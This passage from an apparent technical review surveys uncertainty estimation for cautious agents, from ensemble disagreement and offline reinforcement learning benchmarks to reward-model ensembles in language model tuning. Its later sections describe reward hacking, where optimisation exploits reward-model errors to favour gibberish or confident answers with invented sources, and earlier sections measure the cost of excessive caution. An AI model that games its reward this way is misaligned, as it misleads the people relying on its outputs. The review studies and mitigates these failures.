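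YRC-Bench did not test ensemble disagreement, so its results are only indirect evidence about that method. Its results for Deep SVDD are also hard to interpret, because the paper gives two opposite rules for when the agent hands over control. In the main text, the agent hands over when an observation is unusual, but in the appendix it hands over when the anomaly score is low. If the experiments followed the appendix, Deep SVDD's poor results are weak evidence about novelty detection.

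### Why networks agree when they are wrong

The members of an ensemble usually differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples, so disagreement can reveal only errors that depend on these differences. If every training road was dry, the networks have no data on skidding, whatever their starting weights. The architecture and training method also favour some extrapolations over others, and all members share this bias. Reward models for language models can share errors for the same reasons.

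Architecture can have a strong effect, as it does in graph neural networks, which process connected points, such as places on a road network, by repeatedly combining each point's data with its neighbours'. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested an ensemble of five such networks on predicting traffic speeds at places without measurements. The ensemble's typical error was 13.6, compared with 16.4 for a trivial baseline that predicted the same distribution everywhere. But the ensemble did worse than the baseline on a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, scoring 2.39 against 1.37 (lower is better). Its uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes peaked at places where it had data. A Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grew with distance from the data, scored 0.98 on the same measure.

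On Vieira and colleagues' other datasets, the ensembles generally beat the baseline but gained little over a single network. For classification, they raised the probability given to the correct answers by less than 1%, compared with about 20% on well-known image benchmarks. A network made by averaging the members' weights generally performed worse than one member. These results suggest that the members had reached different weights but computed almost the same function.

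They explain the agreement with a theorem. Every network fits the training points, so disagreement there is close to zero. If each network's predictions also change little between neighbours, disagreement cannot grow much on the way to other points. When the fit is exact, the total variance V of the networks' predictions satisfies

V ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

where ρ limits how much predictions vary between neighbours on average, E_min is the least variation that can fit the data, and λ is small if some points are poorly connected to the training points.

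When a point on a long road is ten places from the nearest measurement in each direction and ρ − E_min is 0.01, the standard deviation of the predictions there can be at most about 0.22. This limit does not depend on how accurate the predictions are.

The reward models in the digit and driving experiments are not graph networks, so this bound doesn't apply to them directly. Ensembles of image models usually disagree more, which fits the digit agent's frequent requests for help with images of clothing.

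### Disagreement in larger networks

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) found that ensembles of larger networks disagreed less, although in theory they should disagree more because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, varying network size and the amount of data. On digits, disagreement fell as the networks grew, and on photographs it collapsed when the networks were large and the data scarce, which is where they had expected it to peak.

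They then used disagreement to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. This worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data. For large networks trained on little data, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the house numbers tended to produce less disagreement than the CIFAR-10 photographs. An agent that relied on such an ensemble would be more cautious in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones.

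*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a wide network may act like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than individual predictions. If single networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 2, the averages of groups of 16 independent networks have a standard deviation of 0.5. Kirsch divided 24 image networks into groups and found that larger groups disagreed less with each other and were somewhat worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

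The same thing may happen inside a single wide network, but this is still a hypothesis. In its favour, Kirsch extracted ten different sub-networks from one wide network trained on digits, and their disagreement nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble. A similar extraction from large pretrained image networks gave mixed results.

An ensemble can disagree less and still detect unfamiliar inputs equally well. In Kirsch's digit experiments, wider networks disagreed less about both digits and clothing, but the AUROC for telling them apart rose slightly. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. A k-of-N policy, however, depends on the predicted values themselves. In the earlier snow example, the average of the two worst predictions was −2.5 for full speed and 0 for crawling. If the networks' differences shrank tenfold around the same averages, these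 values would become 0.65 and 0.54, and the car would drive at full speed, even though snow could still produce more disagreement than any other road.

It is also unclear what the remaining disagreement measures. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analysed simplified networks that have more features than training examples and learn only in the last layer. They proved that the variance among such networks is the expected squared difference between one of them and an infinitely wide version. This variance therefore indicates how much a prediction would change with a bigger model, which may differ from how much it would change with more data. Full neural networks can behave differently, though the paper cites experiments on them with similar results.

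*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) partly defends ensembles. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a part caused by randomness in training and a part caused by which examples happened to be in the dataset. Ensembles capture the first part, which was larger in its experiments. This supports using ensembles for inputs similar to the training data. It gives less support for relying on them in snow after training on dry roads, because a new sample of dry roads would still contain no snow.

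### Cheaper measures of uncertainty

Training hundreds of networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units, as Kahn and colleagues' collision predictors did, but in a single network. It needs only one training run. Fellaji and Pennerath tested it with 30 predictions per picture, and its uncertainty also collapsed in large networks trained on few photographs.

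Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018 to encourage exploration, uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its output f(x) for an input x is arbitrary but fixed. The second, g, learns to reproduce that output on the training data. The uncertainty score is the remaining error:

u(x) = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is small on dry roads because g was trained on them. It is usually larger on snow, which was not in the training data, although g may happen to extrapolate well. Training one extra network takes far less compute than training 2,000.

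Early tests suggested that this score separated familiar from unfamiliar actions too poorly to guide an agent that learns from a fixed dataset. In 2023, Nikulin and colleagues traced the problem to how the networks combined states with actions. After changing that design, they reported results comparable to those of ensemble methods on standard control tasks.

However, random network distillation measures how unfamiliar an input is without using the rewards. When the digit agent sees a shoe, every action gets the same score, including asking for help, so subtracting that score as a penalty would not make the agent ask instead of guess.

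An epistemic neural network keeps the link to rewards. It takes an extra random input z, and different values of z produce different predictions, as if they came from different members of an ensemble. Osband and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2021, add a small network called an epinet to an ordinary one:

prediction = base(x) + epinet(features of x, z)

The epinet has a fixed random part and a part that learns. Training makes the learned part cancel the effect of z where there is data, but some of that effect can remain elsewhere. The large network runs once per input, and only the small epinet has to run again for each z. A k-of-N agent could therefore draw many reward functions with little compute.

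Osband and colleagues reported that an epinet could outperform ensembles of hundreds of networks with orders of magnitude less computation. They judged it by joint predictions, meaning predictions about several outcomes at once. The fair and rigged dice from the introduction have the same odds on the first throw, but the chance of two sixes in a row is one in 36 for the fair die and one in six for the rigged one. Only joint predictions therefore show which uncertainty more data would remove. However, an epinet that makes good joint predictions on familiar kinds of data may still not react to snow. It also has only one base network, whose blind spots affect every draw.

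### From an alarm to an action

Even a perfect detector does not determine what the agent should do next. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) trained a controller for a simulated two-legged walker using camera images of the walker, then made the walker's torso three or five times heavier. A simple detector had an AUROC of at least 0.99 and, at a 5% false-alarm rate, caught over 95% of abnormal cases, including torso weights that Zhao had not used to set it up.

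This is much better than any result in the lander's harder tests, but the task was probably easier. The walker's return was about 935 in a test with altered friction but only about 26 with the heavy torso. Many of the abnormal images must have come from a walker that was already failing, and a cautious agent needs the warning before it starts to fail.

The detector also gave little information about what was wrong. Eight methods for telling familiar kinds of change from new ones did little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67. A signal that something has changed is of little use to a controller, because it doesn't specify which joint should move differently or by how much.

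Zhao tried several responses. Penalising plans that led to unfamiliar states did not help, because the planner had no better plan to switch to. Retraining the controller on the heavy torso lowered its return with the normal torso by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another. A single learned correction applied everywhere lowered that return by 410 points. The best method left the controller unchanged and added a separately trained correction when the detector recognised a heavy torso. This had no significant effect on normal walking, but it improved the return with the heavy torso by only 5 to 8 points, and the walker still barely walked.

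An ensemble of reward models has an advantage over a novelty score because it predicts a reward for each action and so can rank them. A novelty score has to trigger a fallback that someone has chosen. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose fallback is to park at the side of the road, which is sensible if a camera fails but dangerous if the road is flooding.

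## Control benchmarks: penalising uncertainty about dynamics and values

An agent that can predict the results of its actions can compare whole plans and prefer those that still turn out tolerably if its predictions are wrong, so it doesn't need a separate fallback. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) built such an agent, called CARL, in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, and illustrated the idea with someone driving an unfamiliar rental car. The driver has driven other cars but doesn't know exactly how wide this one is or how it brakes, so they take slow, wide turns until it feels familiar.

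CARL first trains an agent on many versions of a task in which accidents do no real damage, such as driving simulated cars of different widths. The agent is never told the width. An ensemble of five networks (three in one task) learns from this mixed experience to predict what happens next, so its predictions for a new car spread over what different cars might do. The agent then moves to a version where an accident ends the attempt, and the ensemble keeps learning from what happens there.

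To choose an action, the agent uses the ensemble to simulate each candidate plan many times. An ordinary planner picks the plan with the highest average reward. Zhang and colleagues tested two cautious planners, one of which was given safety information.

The planner without safety information, CARL (Reward), averages only the worst half of the simulated rewards, which is CVaR at 50%. The other, CARL (State), also learns from labels that mark every catastrophic state in the practice versions, such as the car touching the edge of the road. It picks the plan A that maximises

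R(A) − λ · g(A)

Here R(A) is the plan's average predicted reward. For each step of the plan, g(A) adds the share of networks that assign a catastrophe a probability above 50%. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 10,000 times the number of networks, so the penalty for a predicted catastrophe outweighs almost any reward.

### Being told what is catastrophic

Few experiments compare supplied and learned caution directly, so the results are worth giving in full. They compare both planners with one that has no caution but adapts in the same way:

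| Task | New condition | Told which states are catastrophic | Avoids only low reward | No caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, a running robot | Front foot disabled | Reward about 1,400, fewest catastrophes | About 750 | Nearly 1,200 |
| Pole on a cart | Pole over three times as long as in practice | Above 70 | Above 70 | Lower, with little improvement |
| Driving round a corner | Car twice as wide as in practice | Completes the turn | Does not | Does not |
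| Turning two balls in a robot hand | Six ball sizes, mostly new | Best reward at most sizes, fewest drops | Most drops, lower reward at new sizes | In between |

The reward figures are the best of each run's ten attempts, averaged over ten runs. With the longest pole, even the cautious agents had a catastrophe in almost every attempt, but they kept the pole up longer before it happened.

Without labels, caution did better than no caution on the pole but worse on the half-cheetah and the hand. The setup of the driving task may explain its result. The reward was the negative distance to the goal, plus 100 for arriving, with no stated penalty for touching the edge of the road. Accidents didn't end practice runs either, so an agent that avoided only low reward had little reason to avoid the edge. The same explanation doesn't fit the hand, where dropping a ball carried a large penalty and the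 reward-only agent still dropped more balls.

The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the planners differ in how cautious they are as well as in the information they use. The reward-only planner ignores the better half of its predictions, while the other treats a likely catastrophe as worse than almost any other outcome. Zhang and colleagues chose the 50% cutoff by rule of thumb, and another value might have changed the reward-only results.

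Supplied labels did not prevent excessive caution. Zhang and colleagues counted a network as predicting a catastrophe when its predicted probability reached a threshold. When they lowered that threshold from 50% to 25%, the car often did not make the turn. Sometimes it then hit other road edges that it had not encountered in training.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

CARL can correct a bad prediction once it observes the real outcome, but an agent in offline reinforcement learning cannot try anything out during training. It learns its policy entirely from a fixed dataset, such as recordings of human drivers. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives driving and healthcare as examples of fields where large records exist and trial and error is costly.

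The agent can't test its guesses, and its errors tend to build up. Many algorithms learn a value Q(s, a), the total future reward for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They repeatedly move this estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

The reward r and next state s′ come from the dataset, but a′ is the action the agent's own policy would choose next. Because the policy tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high, the formula passes those overestimates back to earlier states.

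Researchers usually measure offline methods on D4RL, a collection of data recorded mostly from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) reports results on one D4RL dataset, which comes from a mediocre controller for the hopper, a one-legged robot. Imitating the recorded actions scored 54.1, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, scored 0.8. A pessimistic version of SAC scored 100.3.

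### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu and colleagues' algorithm, MOPO, learns an ensemble of dynamics models from the dataset and trains the agent on experience that the models simulate. It reduces every simulated reward by a penalty:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

The term u estimates how wrong the model may be about that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never below the true error and λ is large enough, no policy can earn more in the penalised simulation than it would in reality. To prove this, Yu and colleagues add up the effects of errors along a simulated run. At each step, the model's next state may be better than the real one, but the difference in future reward is at most a constant c times the error, so subtracting γ · c · u is enough to offset it.

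This argument requires a very large penalty. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, then c is 100 and λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99. Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ instead. They also replace u with the largest noise estimate from any network in the ensemble, and acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee.

MOPO's original uncertainty measure was meant to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. However, *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies it as aleatoric and notes that later researchers tried other ensemble-based measures in MOPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement between networks as the typical choice in methods of this kind, but the original penalty, like CAPSULE's safety margin, had no term for it.

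Even so, MOPO scored higher than the same algorithm without a penalty on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets. It could also outperform the behaviour in its data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah running and changed the rewards to favour jumping. Under the new rewards, MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the version without a penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded run. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later adapted the penalty for real robots.

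The penalty lowered the score on only one dataset, which combined expert and mediocre hopper data. MOPO scored 23.7 there, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for imitation. In theory, the agent should do about as well as the policy that produced the data, provided the model is accurate on that data. MOPO scored 81.6 on this kind of dataset in later comparisons, so the size of the shortfall probably depends on tuning and on the version of the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the dataset contains expert behaviour.

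### Taking the lowest of N estimates

An and colleagues' SAC-N needs no model of the dynamics. It trains N networks to estimate Q and uses the lowest of their estimates, both when it updates the values and when it improves the policy. If the estimates for an action follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest of N is on average about

m − b · σ

The multiple b is about 0.60 for two networks, 1.56 for ten and 3.03 for 500. Adding networks therefore has the same effect as raising the penalty on their disagreement.

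For example, suppose an agent has learned from drivers who nearly always stayed behind lorries. Its networks value staying behind at 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. They value overtaking at 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The expected lowest estimates are:

| Networks | Stay behind | Overtake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | Overtake |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.9 | Stay behind |
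| 500 | 6.5 | 3.9 | Stay behind |

The choice changes at seven networks. Subtracting λ standard deviations directly would produce the same change at λ = 1.33. The dataset can't show which choice is right, because it contains almost no overtaking.

Across 18 D4RL datasets, SAC-N scored an average of 84.5, compared with 16.2 for ordinary SAC, which has two networks. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the value of unfamiliar actions whether or not the estimates agree, averaged 73.7. SAC-N also chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did. This suggests that disagreement between estimates can distinguish unfamiliar actions that are probably fine from those that are not.

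Some tasks needed very large ensembles. Five networks or fewer were enough for varied data from a controller's whole training history, but the mediocre hopper data required 500. An and colleagues attribute this to the networks' estimates being too similar. All the networks fit the recorded action, and if their estimates also change at the same rate as the action moves in some direction, they will stay close for nearby actions in that direction, so the agent will detect no uncertainty there.

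EDAC, an improved version of SAC-N, trains its networks to have different slopes around the recorded actions. It averaged 85.2 and needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopper. On a small set of human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, EDAC scored 52.1, compared with 25.8 for imitation and 9.5 for SAC-N.

Hundreds of networks are more practical to use here than in the digit experiments, because these networks are small and run in parallel. On the hopper, each round of training with 500 networks took about twice as long as with ordinary SAC and used four times the memory. EDAC took 44% longer than SAC.

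### Worst cases that cannot all be true

SAC-N takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, so it may produce a combination of values that no single network predicts. Suppose one network values the left lane at 10 and the right lane at 2, while another gives the reverse. SAC-N values both lanes at 2, although each network predicts that one of them is good. If stopping is worth 4, the agent stops, even though choosing a lane at random would average 6 under either network. The same problem affects robust planning when the worst case for one action doesn't restrict the worst case for another.

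Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the separate minimums with a set of plausible combinations of values. SAC-N corresponds to a box that contains every combination between the lowest and highest estimates. Their alternatives are the convex hull, which contains only weighted averages of the networks' predictions, and an ellipsoid fitted around them. With the ellipsoid, the value of a policy is

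mean value − Υ · standard deviation of the policy's value across networks

Υ sets the size of the ellipsoid, usually so that it covers 90% of the predictions. The resulting penalty is similar to the one in SAC-N, but it applies to the policy as a whole. In the lane example, choosing at random has the same value under both networks, so it gets no penalty. Like other robust methods that average within each model, this one ignores how much outcomes vary by chance. If the 2 stood for a crash, most people would rather stop than choose at random.

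Chenreddy and Delage varied the amount of data and the attitude to risk of the policy that collected it. They tested two small problems (swimming against a current and deciding when to replace a worn machine), two control tasks and five Atari games. A score of 100 corresponds to a good reference policy. Some averages over the three attitudes to risk were:

| Task and amount of data | SAC-N | Ellipsoid from an ensemble | Ellipsoid from one epinet | Policy that collected the data |
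|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming, 10 steps per state | 47 | 60 | Not tested | 5 |
| Machine replacement, 10 steps per state | 84 | 90 | Not tested | 93 |
| Pole on a cart, 1,000 steps | 76 | 79 | 77 | 90 |
| Lunar lander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 97 | 97 | 89 |
| Lunar lander, 100,000 steps | 98 | 104 | 106 | 89 |

The ellipsoid helped most when data were scarce. With ten times as much data on machine replacement, SAC-N was slightly ahead, 97 to 95. On two of the tasks with little data, every offline method did worse than the policy that had collected the data, so copying that policy might have been better.

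The epinet version scored higher than SAC-N on all five Atari games. It had the best score of any method on two of them, CQL did on another two, and another established method did on the fifth. These results are averages over only three runs.

The saving in computation comes from dropping the ensemble. On the lunar lander, a round of training took 0.35 seconds with SAC-N and 0.56 seconds with the ellipsoid from an ensemble, so switching to this better uncertainty set alone made training slower. A round took 0.10 seconds with a single epinet, which gives the mean and spread directly. The published comparisons don't include EDAC, which had already reduced the number of networks by up to 90%.

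### Averaging over possible worlds

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) question whether offline agents should assume bad cases at all. In their example, an agent will choose between two slot machines for 100 plays, but its dataset covers only machine A, which pays out half the time. The members of an ensemble trained on this data disagree roughly ten times as much about machine B as about machine A. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the agent never tries B, however good it is.

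Their alternative maximises the average return over the whole belief, using a policy that depends on what has happened so far. The agent tries B for a while and then settles on whichever machine looks better. Suppose it plays B ten times and then chooses correctly. If B pays out 90% of the time, the agent averages 90 wins instead of 50. If B pays out only 10% of the time, it averages 46, so it risks four wins to gain 40.

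This depends on seeing rewards after training. The digit and driving agents of Mohammedalamen and colleagues received no rewards in unfamiliar situations, so they could not have learned about their rewards by trying B. The agent must also survive the experiment. A bad play on a slot machine loses at most one win, but a car that tries an unfamiliar manoeuvre may crash and be unable to try again.

Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the dynamics and rewards. For each simulated run, it picks one model and uses it throughout, and the agent has to work out from experience what kind of world it is in. In deployment, the agent treats the real environment as another such world.

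NEUBAY has no penalty, so it uses long simulations to control overestimated values. The value estimate for an H-step run combines H simulated rewards with the Q value at the end, weighted by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 95% after five steps and 13% after 200. Most of the estimate in a long run therefore comes from the simulated rewards, which are less prone to overestimation if the model is good.

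Long simulations can drift far from reality, so NEUBAY stops a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Earlier methods kept simulations short, but NEUBAY sets no fixed limit apart from the task's own maximum length. On 21 of the 23 tasks with a maximum of 1,000 steps, a quarter of runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. NEUBAY still uses learned uncertainty, but to decide when to stop simulating rather than to lower the reward it expects. When Ni and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold to the level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded steps exceed, the average score on the 12 D4RL walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Reducing the ensemble to 20 models lowered the average from 80.1 to 71.6, and reducing it to five lowered it to 65.9.

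### Which data favour pessimism

NEUBAY's average was below that of the best conservative method in every group of tasks:

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running, with narrower data | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant-like robot in a maze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The comparison for the hand and the maze covers only methods that learn a model. NEUBAY also set the best known average on seven of the 33 individual datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant.

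Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of the 11 low-quality datasets, five of the seven with medium quality and moderate coverage, and only three of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Pessimism therefore seems most useful when the recorded behaviour is decent but shows little variety, because staying close to it works well and the models have little to generalise from. If the recorded behaviour is poor, a policy that stays close to it will probably perform poorly too.

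The results only partly fit the slot-machine argument. If adapting during deployment were the main advantage, an agent without memory should do worse. It did in three of the four groups, and on the maze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, it averaged 1.3 compared with NEUBAY's 43.2. On the NeoRL tasks, however, the agent without memory did slightly better, scoring 66.8 compared with NEUBAY's 64.7.

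Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and kept everything else the same, which gives a direct measure of the cost of too much caution:

| Penalty weight | D4RL walking and running | NeoRL walking and running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

The largest penalty cut the score by more than a quarter on D4RL and a third on NeoRL. The test favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version. Even so, a penalty greatly raised the score on some datasets. On the mediocre hopper data, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8, close to what SAC-N and EDAC achieve. The best penalty weight differed between datasets, and every penalty hurt performance in the maze.

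Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for poor or moderately varied data when the agent can adapt after deployment. They suggest restoring the penalties in safety-critical settings.

### What a benchmark score can show about caution

SAC-N's large improvement over ordinary SAC on these benchmarks is strong evidence that disagreement between networks contains useful information about where value estimates are wrong. But much of this improvement comes from correcting overestimates, which an agent would need to do even if mistakes were harmless. NEUBAY corrects overestimates in a different way and scores similarly on D4RL without pessimistic assumptions.

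The scores also measure average return, not harm. A controller that scores 80 on every run has the same average as one that scores 100 on four runs out of five and 0 on the fifth. Falling lowers the hopper's and walker's scores because it ends the run early, but the tables don't report how often they fall. Zhang and colleagues' count of catastrophes is more informative about harm.

Averages can also hide differences between training runs. On data from a mediocre walker, NEUBAY's record score of 106.4 had a standard deviation of 23.0 across six runs. The previous best method scored 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone deploying a single controller might reasonably prefer the previous method.

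D4RL also tests agents in the same simulated world that produced the data. The agent meets unfamiliar situations only when its own policy departs from the recorded behaviour, so a cautious agent can avoid them by staying close to that behaviour. A car cannot avoid snow this way, because snow falls however the car drives. Zhang and colleagues' tests with wider cars and longer poles are closer to this problem, though the agent had practised on related versions and could continue to learn.

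Finally, researchers usually tune these methods in the same environment they use to test them. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment, and note that this is common practice, including for the methods they compare against. Tuning a penalty weight this way in effect reveals how dangerous unfamiliar actions are in that task. A designer preparing a car for its first snow can't run such a test. Ni and colleagues propose instead choosing settings by simulated performance under the learned belief, which would avoid using the test environment but would share any blind spots in the ensemble.

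## Language models: uncertain reward models and reward hacking

The designers of a simulated robot know its true reward, so they can check whether a penalty helped. Nobody has a formula for the quality of a summary or an email, so developers of language models usually learn a reward from people's choices. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the state, the response is the action and the language model is the policy. Adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text, so the uncertain transitions that caused difficulties for k-of-N don't arise, and the remaining uncertainty is about the reward.

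### Learning a reward from preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual procedure. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model then learns to score responses so that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The reward model is normally a copy of a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

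Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm adjusts the language model itself to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is the response, π is the tuned model and π₀ is the model before tuning. The KL divergence measures how far tuning has moved the probabilities of responses, and a larger λ keeps π closer to π₀.

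The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change a reward model's predictions, so two models can make the same predictions with different scores. Taking the lowest score from several such models would be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

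### How optimisation finds bad responses

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well. A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, but tuning changes the responses the language model writes. The more strongly an algorithm optimises the score, the more it favours responses that the reward model overrates. Gleave and Irving (2022) note in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that tuning can even produce high-scoring gibberish, and that earlier researchers avoided this with a KL penalty.

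The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how quickly errors grow:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Suppose the reward model overrates one response by two points. The error makes that response about seven times as likely, relative to a correctly scored one, at λ = 1, and about 3,000 times as likely at λ = 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution to show that the loss from optimising a faulty reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ.

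To measure reward hacking, experimenters need a true reward to compare with the learned one. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised a language model against a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then often fell.

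### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the same set-up to test three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble. The first takes the average and the second takes the minimum. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

combined score = average − λ · variance

This λ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty and is separate from the weight on the KL divergence.

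Suppose that response A is a plain, correct answer and response B is a confident answer with an invented source. Five reward models score them as follows:

| | Five scores | Average | Minimum | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Response B | 8, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The average favours B because one model rates it very highly. The other two rules favour A, though the third would also choose B if its penalty weight were below about 0.14. Coste and colleagues found that a weight of 0.5 worked best for best-of-N, although many other values worked well.

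The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the main reward models had 44 million. In some experiments, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs, because people who compare responses typically agree only 60–75% of the time. Each ensemble had five members, which differed in the starting weights of the last layer and in the order of the training data.

They tested best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The gold score never started to fall with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the average when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over that of single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

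In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which did noticeably reduce performance. Here, using uncertainty about particular responses let the language model move further from its starting point than relying on a general penalty on change did.

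An ensemble of this kind needs several copies of a single pretrained model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead put three scoring layers on top of one shared network. This design reached a gold score similar to that of three full reward models, with one pass through the training data instead of three.

### What the rules assume

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the agent's belief about a response's reward with a less favourable one, but who pays a price of β times the KL divergence between the two. For an ensemble with scores rᵢ, the worst result the adversary can achieve is

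r̃ = −β · log(average of exp(−rᵢ / β))

When β is very large, the adversary leaves the belief almost unchanged, so the result is close to the average. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the model with the lowest score, so the result approaches the minimum. If the belief is a normal distribution, the result is the average minus the variance divided by 2β. A variance penalty with weight 0.5 therefore corresponds to β = 1.

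The formula and the variance penalty give these values for the two responses above:

| β | A, formula | A, variance penalty | B, formula | B, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.65 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.23 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 | −35.00 |

At β = 10, the variance penalty is accurate for both responses. At β = 1, it is still accurate for A but puts B's score below the lowest that any of the five models gave it. Hahami and colleagues found the same problem in an example with ten models, where eight scored a response well and two scored it poorly.

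As a result, the variance penalty can rank a response above B even though all five models score it lower. For example, if they all score a third response at −0.5, its penalized score is also −0.5, which is higher than B's −0.8. This mistake cannot happen under a k-of-N rule, because raising a response's scores never lowers the average of its k worst.

Each rule therefore assumes something about the reward model's errors. Averaging assumes that uncertainty is irrelevant, while taking the minimum allows for errors of almost any size. The variance penalty assumes that the scores are roughly symmetrical around their average. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because five scores give little information about the shape of a distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to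 the weight on the KL divergence so that developers need not choose a separate penalty weight, but they acknowledge that the two weights serve different purposes.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, penalise the language model more for moving away from its original behaviour where the reward models disagree, but leave the score itself unchanged. In an example with three possible responses, the worst has the most uncertain reward. Over 1,000 simulated sets of reward estimates, ordinary optimisation had a 39% chance of ending up worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for their method.

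They also prove that, with suitably matched limits on how far the policy can move, their method is no more likely than the ordinary one to produce a policy worse than the starting policy. The proof assumes that reward errors average out to zero and are independent across responses. The errors don't average out to zero when all members of an ensemble overrate the same kind of response.

### Weak signals and shared errors

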